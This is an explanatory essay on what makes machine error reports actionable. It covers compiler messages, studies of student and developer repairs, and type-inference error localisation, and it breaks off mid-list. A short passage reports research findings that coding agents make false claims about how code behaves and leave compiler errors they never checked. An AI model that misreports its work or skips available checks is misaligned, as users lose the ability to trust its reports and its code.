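# What makes a machine's error report actionable, from compilers to language models

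## What an error report contains and who reads it

An error report is a message from a machine that something has failed, either in a program it was checking or in its own work. Compilers have printed such messages since the early days of programming, and people have complained about them for nearly as long. *The Human Factors Impact of Programming Error Messages* (Becker, Denny and colleagues, 2022), the record of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, presents a corpus of 330 scientific papers on the subject from 1965 to 2019, and still lists how to assess a message among the open problems. Language models now write and read error messages, and they also fail at tasks of their own, often without producing any message.

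### The machines

A compiler translates a program from the language a programmer writes into instructions a processor can carry out, and rejects any program that breaks the rules of the language. Python, used in the example below, has an interpreter, which runs the program directly but checks its grammar first. *The Error that is the Error message* (Heemskerk, 2020), a master's thesis on Python's error messages, sorts mistakes by their effect on the program. A compile error breaks a rule of the language, so the program never runs. A runtime error stops the program midway, for instance when it tries to divide by zero. A logical error breaks no rule, so the program runs to the end but does the wrong thing, and no message appears.

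A type checker, often part of the compiler, sorts the values in a program into types, such as numbers and text. Without running the program, it checks that each operation receives values of a type it can handle. Some type checkers also work out the types that the programmer didn't write down, which is called type inference.

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, checks mathematical proofs roughly as a type checker checks programs. Someone writes the proof in a formal language, and the software checks every step against the rules of a logic. It stops at gaps that a human referee would accept.

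A language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text. It produces an answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. Developers train it further to produce answers that get high ratings from people or automatic tests. But the model can answer a question without checking its answer against any rule for correctness.

An agent is a language model that acts in a loop. The model requests a tool, such as a compiler or a file editor, and the surrounding software runs it and returns the result as text. The model then continues from there and can use the result to check its work. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, a January 2026 study, gave models access to a compiler, and syntax errors fell by 75% and references to undefined functions by 87%. The change was smallest, at 35.7%, for stray formatting marks around the code, and one explanation the paper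 offers is that the compiler's message for those was ambiguous.

### The parts of a report

Here is a faulty Python program.

```
expected = {9: 1, 18: 2, 19: 2,
            27: 3, 28: 3, 29: 3,
some_other_code = foo()
```

The curly brace on line 1 opens a dictionary (a table of paired values), but nothing closes it. The release notes for Python 3.10 (Python, 2021) use a slightly longer version of this program to show a change in the error messages. Older versions printed line 3 and `SyntaxError: invalid syntax`. Version 3.10 prints line 1 and `SyntaxError: '{' was never closed`.

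Both messages give *notice of failure*, reporting that something is wrong and the program did not run. The old one also gives the *detection point*, the place where the machine detected the error. A *cause statement* identifies what went wrong. "Invalid syntax" barely qualifies because it gives only the class of the error, while the remark about the brace clearly does. Neither message includes a *next step*, an instruction on what to do, though the newer wording makes the fix fairly clear. Neither includes a *witness*, a concrete input or execution that shows the failure happening, because a program with a syntax error never runs.

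The parser, the component that works out the program's grammatical structure, reads from left to right and detects the error on line 3. Line breaks have no meaning inside an open brace, so after the comma at the end of line 2 the parser expects another entry. It reads `some_other_code` as the next key in the table, then stops when it reaches an equals sign where the grammar requires a colon. The detection point is therefore a line with no mistake in it. The *origin*, where the programmer made the mistake, is the end of line 2, where the closing brace should be. Strictly speaking, the newer message misses the origin too, because it shows the opening brace, which is correct, and leaves the reader to look for the missing closing brace.

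Readers tend to edit where an error message points. In *Mind Your Language*, Marceau, Fisler and Krishnamurthi (2011) interviewed four students about DrRacket, a programming environment for beginners that highlights a piece of code with each error. The students had at first assumed that the problem lay inside the highlight. The researchers found that highlights in the beginner messages had five different meanings, among them "this parenthesis is unmatched" and "the parser expected something after this". The students' assumption fits at most two of the five. With only four students, the interviews cannot show how common this assumption is.

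Language models also seem to have more trouble with errors that originate far from the reported line. *Verifiers in the Loop* (2026) examined models translating programs from C into Rust and grouped the failed first attempts by the compiler's error code. Checking the code while the model was still generating it rescued 54.4% of the attempts that had failed on a method lookup, an error usually repaired on the reported line. It rescued 30.6% of those that had failed on an unresolved name, which is usually repaired at an import or declaration further up. The two kinds of error also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of distance alone.

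An error does not always have a single origin. For example, a programmer may define a variable under one spelling and use it under another. Tobias Kohn, in a talk that Becker and colleagues summarise, questions the assumption that the definition has the correct spelling, and proposes treating most programming errors as inconsistencies between places in the code. Given the misspelled name `schwarschild_black_hole`, Python 3.10 suggests the defined name, `schwarzschild_black_hole`, in a "did you mean" question. If the typo had been in the definition, Python would have suggested the typo. GCC's *User Experience Guidelines*, written for developers of a widely used family of compilers, recommend showing both locations whenever two places in the code disagree. Rust's *Errors and lints*, a guide for developers of the Rust compiler, advises against "did you mean" and recommends stating that something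 with a similar name exists.

The same guide separates the cause of an error from the next step. The error message should not suggest a repair. Suggestions go into a separate "help" message, each with a confidence level that other software can use to determine whether to apply it automatically. This caution is reasonable because a compiler can correctly reject a program but suggest a bad repair. In GCC, for example, a suggestion to insert `typename` without a space after it turns `T::type` into `typenameT::type`. *An Empirical Study of Rust-Specific Bugs in the rustc Compiler* (2025) found that 12.62% of the bugs it examined involved a poor repair suggestion, about twice the share that involved an incorrect warning or error. Marceau and colleagues go further, arguing that messages for beginners should propose no solutions, because students treat the tool as an oracle and no proposal covers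 every case. However, the students they interviewed wanted messages that proposed solutions.

### What makes a report actionable

An error report is actionable for a given reader if, compared with a bare notice of failure, it makes that reader more likely to make the right repair or reduces the effort of making it. The reader is whoever must act, whether a student, a professional programmer or an agent. Other definitions are based on the message's content. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), for example, counts a message as actionable if it connects the failure to a likely cause and a useful next step. That is a sensible recipe, but a message can follow it without changing the fix rate, the share of attempts in which the reader repairs the fault.

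The definition has to include the reader because the same words can work for one person and fail for another. One student in the DrRacket interviews spent two and a half minutes on a message about a "function body" without making progress. When the interviewer pointed to the body of another function to show what the phrase meant, the student fixed the error. An agent may instead lack the means to act on a message. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) collected 3,001 error messages from 150 servers that offer tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol, and considers whether the reader of a message can act on it. An instruction to renew a password may be perfect for the developer who runs the server but useless to an agent with no access to the account.

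The definition also has to cover the repair, because it is easy to make an error message go away without fixing the program. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) gave models feedback on compilation errors in code they had generated. It counted an error as fixed only if the code then passed all its tests, and as partially fixed if the error was gone but tests still failed. The models fully fixed 5.3% of undeclared-variable errors. A model can remove such an error by declaring the variable, but to fix the program it has to work out from the rest of the code what the variable should contain.

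An error report can be accurate without being actionable. Before Python 3.10, a file containing only `x = (` produced the message `unexpected EOF while parsing` (EOF means end of file). The message was accurate, since the file did end before the expression was complete. But Galindo Salgado (2021), in *Improve error messages regarding unclosed parentheses*, called it "quite uninformative of the actual problem" and wrote the change that now points to the open bracket. A warning in GCC's guidelines has a similar defect. It reports that the compiler ignored the attribute `noinline` but gives no reason. The improved version adds that the attribute applies only to functions and that the programmer had attached it to a variable.

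Nor does a report need to be complete to be of help. Wrenn and Krishnamurthi (2017), in *Error Messages Are Classifiers*, discuss a program in the language Pyret that adds up two numbers, 5 and 10, and then the text "cat". The report marks a line and states that the addition failed on the values 15 and "cat". These values are a witness. The number 15 appears nowhere in the program, so without the report the reader would have to work it out, and many programmers could make the repair from this alone. The authors then list fourteen pieces of information relevant to the repair, and score the report as one would score a search engine:

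- precision, the share of the reported information that is relevant, is 1;
- recall, the share of the relevant information that the report conveys, is 7/14, or one half.

The message omits the rule that Pyret's plus sign requires either two numbers or a text on the left. One could add the rule, along with the exact location of every item, but higher recall takes more of the reader's attention. When Wrenn and Krishnamurthi tried giving locations this way, the messages soon became unmanageably long, so they linked words to code with matching colours instead.

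*Beyond the Traceback* notes from earlier research that clear messages do not always lead to successful repairs. In *How Should Compilers Explain Problems to Developers?*, 68 professional developers compared error messages. They preferred a well-argued message to a badly argued one when neither offered a solution, but they would accept the bad argument if it came with a solution. This is good evidence of what developers like, but it does not show which message would have helped them repair more programs.

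An error report might help with a repair even if its explanation is false. In one experiment in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026), a record of the program's execution plus a model-written note led to two repairs in six attempts, against none in six under each of three control conditions. The paper presents this as a useful repair alongside a false explanation. Two repairs in six attempts is very weak evidence, and in another of the paper's comparisons the notes did worse than no notes. Still, because a false explanation might help, one has to check whether a stated cause is true separately from whether it helps with repair.

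### Rules on one side, unchecked answers on the other

Conventional tools start with a large advantage. In Wrenn and Krishnamurthi's model, a runtime error involves the program, the values it produced, and the constraints those values violated. A type error involves types instead of values. By the time the tool rejects the program, it has all of this information, including the steps that led to the conflict, so writing the report is largely a matter of choosing what to include. For example, the parser had read the unclosed brace long before it reached line 3, but the old message left it out.

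The tool has no access to the programmer's intention. *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing compilation errors, notes that compilers often report symptoms instead of root causes, and that a single message can fit several plausible repairs. Tools with stricter rules have the same problem. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), which used a tool that checks proofs about programs, found that current messages about memory-related failures often miss the root cause. Even so, the reader can start from the rule that was violated.

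A language model's wrong answer is more like Heemskerk's logical error. It usually violates no rule that the model has checked, so the model doesn't stop and no error message appears. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examined the claims that coding agents made while working on real software. Claims about the existing code were wrong 13.5% of the time, and claims about how a repair would work were wrong 14.7% of the time. Over half the errors were misstatements, typically about how existing functions and files behave. Such a claim looks plausible until someone traces the code. Claims about the task itself were the most reliable, with an error rate of at most 8.1% in any model. So the agents understood fairly well what the user wanted, which a compiler never does, but were less reliable in judging whether the code would do it.

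An unstated assumption can also cause trouble. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (2026) describes a model that inspects a function and assumes the function will receive only valid blocks of memory. The conclusion may follow from that assumption but be useless to someone whose program violates it. In a different kind of failure, the assumptions are reasonable but the inference is wrong, and the model reports no bug in a version of the program that contains one.

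Giving the model a tool helps only if the model uses it. *Trellis* (2026) tested coding agents built on three openly available models. Of the attempts that produced a final piece of code, 24–37% introduced at least one compiler error, and 30–74% of those still had compiler errors at the end. In 17–38% of the attempts that ended with compiler errors, the agent had never compiled the affected file after introducing at least one of the errors, although doing so would have produced a precise report.

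Outside programming, there is often no compiler to check a model's output. A model that reports its own failure (a self-report) then has to identify both the fault and the standard that makes it a fault. Which parts of an error report raise the fix rate, and for which readers? Can training teach a language model to state when and why it has failed, or even the conditions under which it will fail, as usefully as a type checker reports a type error?

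## Compiler messages and the people who read them

Researchers have complained about compiler messages since at least 1976, when Litecky and Davis found that COBOL, a language for business software, gave students inadequate feedback. Similar complaints followed about Pascal, C, C++ and Java. Becker, Glanville and colleagues (2016), in *Effective Compiler Error Message Enhancement for Novice Programming Students*, recount this history and find it disturbing that recent complaints so closely resemble those of the 1970s.

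In 2019 Becker and eleven co-authors surveyed this scattered literature. They concluded that compiler messages still cause substantial difficulty, particularly for beginners, and drew up guidelines for writing better ones. Wilson (2021) reduces the guidelines to ten headings in a review with the same title as the survey, *Compiler Error Messages Considered Unhelpful*. Messages should be readable, put little load on the reader's memory and give the context of the error. They should have a positive tone, include examples of similar errors, offer solutions or hints, and give learners extra support. They should also allow interaction, present a logical argument and appear at the right time.

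The survey labels each guideline as historical, anecdotal or empirical, according to the evidence behind it. A guideline with only historical or anecdotal support may still be good advice, but it is based on tradition or teachers' experience rather than a test.

The advice to offer solutions is especially contentious. Marceau, Fisler and Krishnamurthi advise the opposite for beginners, and Wrenn and Krishnamurthi find the literature split. The designers of GREATERP, a tutoring program for Lisp, preferred hints to solutions because they wanted students to work out repairs themselves. The designers of BlueFix thought students would learn from examples, so their tool suggests repairs from a database of other people's fixes. According to Prather, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *On Novices' Interaction with Compiler Error Messages*, a student sees the compiler's own message first, a rewritten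 one if the same error comes up again, and a suggested repair only the third time in a row.

Software engineers use "anti-pattern" to mean a common design habit that does harm. *Applying Software Engineering Anti-patterns to Programming Error Messages* sets out to catalogue the recurring features that make error messages unhelpful or harmful, so that teachers can warn students about them and language developers can avoid them. Its pilot study is meant to confirm that these anti-patterns occur in real messages. Showing that they do harm would require a study of what readers do after seeing the messages.

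### Do programmers read the messages?

Some researchers suspected that better messages made no difference because students didn't read them. Barik, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Do Developers Read Compiler Error Messages?*, used an eye tracker to test whether people read the messages. Their 56 participants came from undergraduate and graduate software engineering courses and had an average of 1.4 years of professional experience. Each participant worked in Eclipse, a widely used Java editor, and had five minutes to repair each of ten faults. The researchers planted the faults in an established open-source library, choosing kinds of error that an earlier study of 26 million builds at Google had found to be frequent and slow to repair. A repair counted as correct only if the library's tests then passed.

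The participants did read the messages. Depending on the task, 13–25% of their fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) fell on areas showing error text, and 65–80% fell on the source code. That is a lot of attention for what was usually a single short message, though some of it went to a popup of proposed repairs, which was counted as part of the error areas.

The messages were also hard to read. Eye fixations tend to last longer on difficult text, and they averaged 419 milliseconds on error messages, compared with 394 on source code and 275 for silent reading of English in earlier research. Barik and colleagues suggest that this is because a message mixes English with code and because the reader has to keep switching between the message and the program to understand it.

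The more often participants looked back at a message, the less likely they were to repair the fault. The relationship was statistically very clear (p < 0.0001) but not strong, with an R² of 0.16, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. The researchers treat these return visits as a sign that the message was hard to read, and conclude that such messages contribute to failure. But their model pools all ten tasks and uses return visits as its only predictor. If a fault were difficult for some other reason, people would also return to the message and fail to repair the fault, so this result can't show that the wording caused the failures.

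In one task, the researchers had renamed a method `sublist`, so it no longer matched the inherited method it was supposed to replace, `subList` with a capital L. The method had the annotation `@Override`, which tells the compiler to check that an inherited method of the same name exists. Eclipse reported that `sublist` "must override or implement a supertype method". Only 2 of 55 participants corrected the spelling. Six ran out of time, and the other 47 made the error disappear without repairing the program, either by deleting the annotation or by adding an empty `sublist` method to the parent class.

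One of the repairs Eclipse proposed was to delete the annotation. In this task, participants spent 10% of their fixations on the popup listing these proposals, compared with at most 6% in any other task. Across the study, wrong repairs took 20 seconds longer on average than correct ones, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain them. The message was accurate and people read it, but it didn't include the almost identical name one step further up the class hierarchy.

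In a later paper, *How Should Compilers Explain Problems to Developers?*, Barik and other colleagues examined what such messages lack. They used the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a claim needs grounds and a rule connecting the grounds to the claim. By that standard, the `sublist` message is only a claim. It omits the annotation that triggered the check and the fact that the compiler found no inherited method called `sublist`.

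The researchers also studied how people explain compiler messages on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, across seven programming languages. The explanations took three forms: a repair, a simple argument, or a longer argument with additional evidence. They are useful to anyone designing messages because programmers chose to write them for other programmers. Like the developers' preferences, though, they don't show which form leads to more correct repairs.

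### Judging a message by the next edit

Marceau and colleagues judged error messages by what students did after reading them. They followed 60 students through six weekly 50-minute lab sessions in an introductory course that used DrRacket. The software recorded every keystroke and saved a copy of the program whenever an error appeared, so the researchers could replay each student's response.

One student had forgotten to close a function's parameter list after the parameter `name`. DrRacket therefore parsed the body of the function as a second parameter, highlighted it, and reported that it had expected a name but found something else. The student typed the word `name` into the highlighted code. This makes no sense as a repair, but the student had reasonably read the message as an instruction to put `name` there.

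To score such responses, Marceau, Fisler and Krishnamurthi (2011), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Error Messages Designed for Novice Programmers*, presented a rubric that works for any programming language. Two experienced instructors independently put each edit into one of five categories:

- **Deleted:** the student removed the problematic code wholesale.
- **Unrelated:** the edit had nothing to do with the message and didn't help.
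- **Different:** the edit had nothing to do with the message, but corrected another error or made progress in some other way.
- **Partial:** the student seemed to have understood at least some of the message and was trying to act on it.
- **Fixed:** the edit repaired the reported error, even if others remained.

*On The Design of Error Messages Aimed at Novice Programmers* (Marceau, Fisler and Krishnamurthi, 2010) gives counts for the first lab session. In DrRacket's teaching language, `define` introduces a function and `cond` chooses between cases.

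| Kind of error | Edits scored | Fixed | Partial | Different | Unrelated | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched parenthesis | 26 | 19 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Undefined name | 33 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Syntax of `define` | 32 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 2 |
| Syntax of `cond` | 31 | 13 | 4 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| Syntax of a function call | 29 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Wrong number of arguments | 21 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

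Students fixed about three quarters of the unmatched parentheses and undefined names, but only 31–42% of the other errors. This may be because DrRacket highlights just the offending parenthesis or name in those two cases, and students soon learn to recognise this pattern. Some mistakes are also harder to fix than others, so a low fix rate doesn't prove that the message is bad. The mix of errors also changes during a course. In the fifth week, errors about the number of arguments surged because students were building tree structures out of deeply nested function calls.

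A more serious limitation of the rubric is that an edit can count as "fixed" even if it makes the program worse. Deleting `@Override` in Barik's task would probably be one such edit. Marceau and colleagues describe a similar case from a student outside their study, who defined a picture of a red light as a constant, then put parentheses around its name when using it. In this language, parentheses signal a function call, so DrRacket reported that it had expected a function name. The student replaced the constant's name with its full definition, which happened to be a function call. The error went away, but the program now repeated code that the constant was meant to hold. Running tests after the repair, as Barik and colleagues did, catches some of these false fixes, though tests wouldn't catch a design that is only clumsy.

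Wrenn and Krishnamurthi applied the same rubric to Pyret after colour-coding its messages. They counted "unrelated" and "partial" edits as poor responses and excluded "deleted" and "different" edits. In 283 failed attempts to compile or run a program, students responded poorly to 10.5% of the errors. The same calculation on the DrRacket counts above gives 46%. The difference is weak evidence for coloured messages because the Pyret students had a semester's experience and the DrRacket students were in their first lab.

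The results within Pyret aren't encouraging for the colours either. Students responded poorly to 12.5% of the errors that could have coloured highlights, compared with 5.4% of parse errors, which can't have them because the program has no complete structure to highlight. Parse errors may be easier to repair, though. Wrenn and Krishnamurthi treat the study as a check that the new messages did no harm.

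### Words and highlights

The DrRacket team had chosen the vocabulary of its error messages carefully and used it consistently. To test whether students understood it, Marceau and colleagues took 15 technical terms from the most frequent messages, including "argument", "clause" and "selector", and asked students at three universities to circle an example of each in a short program. Each quiz covered five terms. The 163 students who responded had used DrRacket for at least a couple of months, but only four of the 15 terms had a success rate above 50%. In a talk on the work, the researchers showed how a message might read to these students by replacing its nouns with nonsense words: "expected only one rimagole for the blah's foo".

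None of the lecturers, all experienced in teaching introductory courses, had thought to check their vocabulary against DrRacket's, but some happened to use terms in class that others didn't, which allowed a comparison. After adjusting for the difficulty of each term and differences between the universities, the researchers estimated that use in class raised the score by 13.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 24.7). Teaching the terms therefore helps, but perhaps not much.

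A second quiz, with 79 students, showed the terms inside real error messages, but the results were little better. Students also had trouble with the grammar of the messages. Many DrRacket messages state what the parser expected and then what it found, and the expected item is usually missing from the code. When the researchers asked which code the expected item referred to, only 46% of the answers correctly indicated that there was none.

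Students did better with highlights. They could usually match the highlighted code to the right phrase in the message, at least for errors found before the program ran, so their habit of editing inside the highlight is harder to explain as simple confusion. Marceau and colleagues suggest that editing there may be an easy default, or that the bright colour attracts too much attention.

A highlight can also mislead an attentive reader. When a function call doesn't match the function's definition, DrRacket highlights only the call, although the mistake may be in the definition. One student recognised the problem by reading that the function expected five arguments and had received four. The student then looked at the definition, but said the highlight had been misleading.

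The researchers proposed a simpler vocabulary, with "function" replacing "procedure", "selector" and "predicate", for example. They also found that developers of add-on libraries were writing messages in their own styles, and drafted a four-page guide listing allowed words, forbidden words and grammar rules. The evidence for this approach is indirect, though it seems sensible. When the researchers gave some students a glossary with the second quiz, they found no reliable improvement, but the study was too small to rule one out.

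### One mistake, many messages

A single mistake can produce several error messages. After a syntax error, the parser has to choose a place to resume, and a wrong choice can make it report errors in correct code. If a definition is missing, the compiler can report an error at every place that depends on it. Programmers call these follow-on messages cascading errors. Fixing the original mistake removes them.

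The standard advice to beginners is to fix the first error, ignore the rest and recompile. Tools can make this advice harder to follow. Becker and colleagues point out that Expresso, which checks students' Java code before compilation, goes through the code several times, so its messages may not appear in line order.

The advice also assumes that the first message leads to the origin of the error, but it doesn't always. In one task, Barik and colleagues deleted the method `isEmpty` from a parent class. Eclipse displayed two messages, each reporting that a different child class had to implement `isEmpty`. Of 54 participants, 49 added the method to both child classes, four ran out of time, and one restored it to the parent. Starting with the first message would have led to the same wrong repair.

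Barik and colleagues think a single message naming the parent class would probably have led the programmer to the right repair. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also acknowledge that the compiler can't easily tell which message is appropriate, because the program alone doesn't show that somebody has just deleted a method from the parent. A record of recent edits would help the compiler choose.

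The number of messages seems to matter less than where they point. Another fault in the study, a type with its key and value swapped, also produced two messages, and all 55 participants repaired it. A wrong version number in the name of an imported library produced the same message 50 times. Nobody repaired that fault incorrectly, but 25 of the 55 participants ran out of time.

### Trials of rewritten messages

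If the wording of messages is part of the problem, students with better messages should do better. The trials disagree on whether they do.

In 2014 Denny, Luxton-Reilly and Carpenter reported in *Enhancing Syntax Error Messages Appears Ineffectual* that rewritten error messages had no significant effect. For two weeks of an accelerated summer course, 83 students wrote short pieces of Java on a website that supplied the first line of each method. The rewritten messages included an example of the error and how to correct it. The researchers compared students' consecutive failed submissions, their total failed submissions, and the number of attempts they needed to resolve three common errors. Students with rewritten messages made fewer failed submissions in total, but individual students varied so much that the difference could easily have been chance.

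Becker and colleagues got a positive result two years later with Decaf, a Java editor they had built for the purpose. Decaf added a plainer explanation to 30 of the compiler's messages and kept the original text visible. About 100 first-year students used Decaf without the explanations, and about 100 students in the following year's course used it with the explanations. The analysis covers four weeks of each course.

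The group with explanations produced 19,785 errors, 32% fewer than the 29,015 in the earlier group. The median number of errors per student fell from 132 to 109 for the 30 messages that Decaf explained (p = 0.048), but the groups didn't differ significantly on the messages it didn't explain. Students also got stuck less often. The median number of runs per student in which consecutive compilations gave the same error on the same line fell from 37 to 27 (p = 0.012).

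The comparison with unexplained messages is a clever check on whether the second group was simply stronger, in which case errors of every kind should have fallen. But unexplained messages made up only about a fifth of all errors, so a real difference there would have been harder to detect. One of them, `'.class' expected`, did become significantly less common. The researchers suggest that the explanation of a related error may have helped with this one too, but the drop could equally mean that the two year groups differed.

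The number of errors is also an imperfect measure, because a student who writes less code will make fewer of them, and one mistake can set off a cascade that adds several to the total. The fall in repeated errors is better evidence that the explanations helped students fix errors, because it tracks whether a student got past a particular one.

A third trial, by Pettit, Homer and Gee (2017), used Athene, a system that automatically assesses students' C++ programs. Its results were inconclusive, and neither showed nor ruled out that rewritten messages were more helpful than the standard ones.

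Prather and colleagues list five possible reasons for the conflicting results. Students may not read the rewritten messages, researchers may be measuring the wrong thing, the effects may be hard to measure, or the messages may be badly designed. The fifth possibility is that the messages are good but students are too occupied with the programming task to take them in.

The team returned to Athene to test the first and last of these explanations. In quizzes, without the pressure of an assignment, students understood the rewritten messages better than the standard ones. The researchers then watched 31 students individually for an hour each as they programmed and thought aloud. Most read the rewritten messages and generally made effective changes afterwards, but their measured results were not substantially better than the control group's. These findings count against the idea that students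 ignore the messages and fit the idea that busy students get less from a good message, although a study of 31 students could also have missed a modest benefit.

Small details of presentation can also matter. In an earlier pilot, Athene put its extra explanation behind a button labelled "Need More Help?". Most participants, including some who were struggling, refused to click it because they felt it would be almost like cheating. The researchers changed the label to "More Information".

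Differences in the trials' designs could also produce different results even if rewritten messages have the same modest benefit everywhere. The Decaf trial had more than twice as many students as the 2014 trial and ran for twice as long, so it had a better chance of detecting a small effect. The 2014 trial also gave its control group an advantage, because those students could see up to two compiler messages at once and could sometimes fix two mistakes before resubmitting, while the other group saw only one rewritten message.

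The benefit probably depends on the original message too. Neither trial found a significant improvement for a missing semicolon, where Java's own message, `';' expected`, already contains the fix. In the Decaf trial, errors with the much vaguer message "not a statement" fell from an average of 21.0 per student to 10.7.

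## Type errors reported far from the mistake

A compiler message can be accurate and clearly worded and still point at correct code. This problem is common in languages with type inference, such as OCaml and Haskell. Programmers can leave out type annotations, which state the type of a variable or function, so the compiler has to infer types from how the program uses each value. Beginners tend to edit where a message points, and *Learning to Blame* (Seidel, Sibghat and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which beginners often ignored the message itself.

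Their main example is an OCaml function that a student wrote to add up the numbers in a list.

```
1  let rec sumList xs =
2    match xs with
3    | []   -> []
4    | h::t -> h + sumList t
```

`match` distinguishes two cases. Line 3 gives the result for an empty list, which should be 0, but the student wrote `[]`, the empty list. For any other list, line 4 splits off the first element, `h`, from the remainder, `t`, and adds `h` to the sum of `t`. Line 4 is correct, but OCaml reports the error there, at the recursive call `sumList t`. The message gives the call's type as `'a list`, a list with elements of some unknown type, where the compiler expected `int`, a whole number.

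### How the compiler arrives at the wrong line

Type inference resembles solving a set of equations. The compiler gives every unknown type a letter and adds an equation, or constraint, each time the program uses a value. For `sumList`, `a` is the type of the argument, `r` is the type of the result, `e` is the type of the argument's elements, `b` is the type of the elements in the list that line 3 returns, and `p` is the type of the operator on line 4.

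| | Constraint | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `a = list(e)` | Lines 3 and 4 compare the argument with list patterns |
| 2 | `r = list(b)` | Line 3 returns `[]` |
| 3 | `p = int → int → int` | The operator on line 4 is `+` |
| 4 | `p = e → r → r` | Line 4 applies the operator to `h` and `sumList t`, and returns the result |

An arrow type lists the arguments first and the result last, so `int → int → int` describes an operator that takes two integers and returns an integer. Constraint 4 contains `r` twice because the recursive call returns a value of type `r` and line 4 must return the same type.

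OCaml solves such constraints by unification. This procedure takes two types that have to be equal and compares them part by part. When it meets an unknown, it fills in a value and keeps that value from then on. When it meets two known types that differ, it stops with an error. Slightly simplified, it proceeds like this:

1. Constraint 1 sets `a` to `list(e)`.
2. Constraint 2 sets `r` to `list(b)`.
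3. Constraint 3 sets `p` to `int → int → int`.
4. Constraint 4 requires `int → int → int` to equal `e → r → r`. Comparing the first parts sets `e` to `int`.
5. Comparing the second parts requires `int` to equal `r`, which is already `list(b)`. A whole number is never a list, so unification fails.

By step 5 the compiler has reached the second operand of `+`, which is `sumList t`, and it reports the error there.

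The reported location depends on the order of the code. If the student had put line 4 above line 3, the function would behave the same, but the compiler would set `r` to `int` first and then report `[]`, the actual mistake. Researchers call this traversal bias. When two expressions conflict, the compiler tends to report whichever one it checks later.

In this function, a student who edits only the reported expression, `sumList t`, will get another type error, whatever they write there. Replacing it removes the first `r` in constraint 4 but not the second. Line 4 still returns a whole number, and line 3 still returns a list.

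### Showing every location in the conflict

One remedy is to show all the code that takes part in the conflict, which researchers call a type error slice. *ChameleonIDE* (2023) describes slices as complete and minimal. A tool can compute one by finding a minimal unsatisfiable subset, a group of constraints that conflict but stop conflicting if any one is removed.

In `sumList`, constraints 2, 3 and 4 form such a group, and constraint 1 is not part of it. The slice that Seidel and colleagues give for this function therefore includes the returned `[]`, the addition and the recursive call, but not `t`. A slice guarantees that no change outside it can resolve the conflict, but it doesn't show which part inside it is wrong, so the reader has to decide.

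A slice can still leave a lot to read. In the student programs that Seidel and colleagues collected, a slice contained ten expressions on average, and about three of them were correct places to make the repair. Kopinsky, Pientka and Si (2024), in *Modernizing SMT-Based Type Error Localization*, mention a recent system that draws the flow of types between all the locations involved, and note that its designers reported "information overload".

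For decades, hardly anyone tested type error slices on programmers. *ChameleonIDE*, an interactive tool for Haskell, presents what its developers believe is the first user-centred evaluation of interactive debugging with slices. According to *An Interactive Debugger for Rust Trait Errors* (Gray, Crichton and Krishnamurthi, 2025), the effects on task performance were extremely small.

An annotation can help because it records some of what the programmer intended. If the student had declared that `sumList` returns an `int`, the compiler would have reported line 3. But if the student had mistakenly declared a list, it would have reported line 4, with even less justification. Carroll, Madhavapeddy and Omar (2026) cite research in which programmers adding annotations to existing code got them wrong 49% of the time.

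Their own method is for bidirectional type systems, which distinguish the type an expression has from the type its surroundings require. It produces one slice showing the code that gives the expression its type and another showing the code that imposes the requirement. In one of their examples, a programmer puts a wrong annotation on a function that combines two parsers, then uses the function correctly further down. The type checker checks that use against the annotation and reports the correct use as an error. The slices reduce the program to the annotation and the structure of the code that conflicts with it, so the programmer can judge which is wrong.

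Carroll and colleagues prove that a minimal slice exists for every such question, and that asking about a smaller part of a type never requires a larger slice. A slice is minimal if nothing more can be removed from it, though it may not be the smallest possible. Finding the smallest slice is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for every program, so the version they built for the programming environment Hazel uses a quick approximation. They make no claims about its usability.

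There is some evidence that slices change what people try to repair. Bañados Schwerter, Garcia and colleagues (2025) studied errors in gradually typed languages, which check some types before the program runs and others during the run. They gave 30 people with software industry experience six faulty TypeScript programs each. For three of the six, the editor blurred all code that could not have contributed to the error. The researchers prepared these slices in advance because no working tool existed yet.

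In one program, a loop removed three items from a list instead of two. A later function then received the number 2 and failed when converting it to capital letters. Without a slice, 36% of participants marked the conversion line as needing a change. With a slice, only 6% did, and 78% wanted to change the list, which contained both text and a number. Changing the list is reasonable, but the researchers had planted the mistake in the loop.

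Another program passed a function that returned a number to a function that required one returning text. Without slices, 80% of participants proposed changing the receiving function, even though its code agreed with its annotation. With slices, 57% proposed changing the passed function. The participants seem to have trusted working code over annotations, much as most of Barik's participants got rid of the `@Override` error without correcting the misspelled name.

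In 30% of the tasks with a slice, the participant never looked at the full program. Participants gave the interface a respectable 75.7 out of 100 on a standard usability scale. But they couldn't edit or rerun the programs, so the study couldn't measure how often they fixed the errors. It also didn't compare slices with blame reports, the existing way to trace such errors.

### The cheapest change that would satisfy the compiler

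In *Finding Minimum Type Error Sources*, Pavlinovic, King and Wies (2014) narrow the choice by ranking possible repairs. They define an error source as a set of locations that a programmer could change to make the program type-check. Each location has a weight, and their tool looks for the error source with the lowest total weight. They assume that a programmer is more likely to have made one small mistake than several mistakes or a large one.

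To find it, they use a MaxSMT solver, which builds on two simpler kinds of solver. A satisfiability solver takes a set of logical conditions and either finds values that make them all true or proves that none exist. An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") can do this with conditions about particular subjects, in this case equations between types. If the conditions conflict, a MaxSMT solver finds the set with the greatest total weight that can all be true together. The conditions it leaves out correspond to the locations that someone would have to change.

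Some conditions are "hard", so the solver may never leave them out. The researchers treat code from external libraries this way. For `sumList`, the solver may therefore suggest that the student used the wrong operator, but not that `+` should work differently. All other conditions are "soft", with a weight equal to the size of the expression they come from. The search on `sumList` goes roughly as follows:

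1. The tool tries to keep everything. The SMT solver finds that constraints 2, 3 and 4 conflict.
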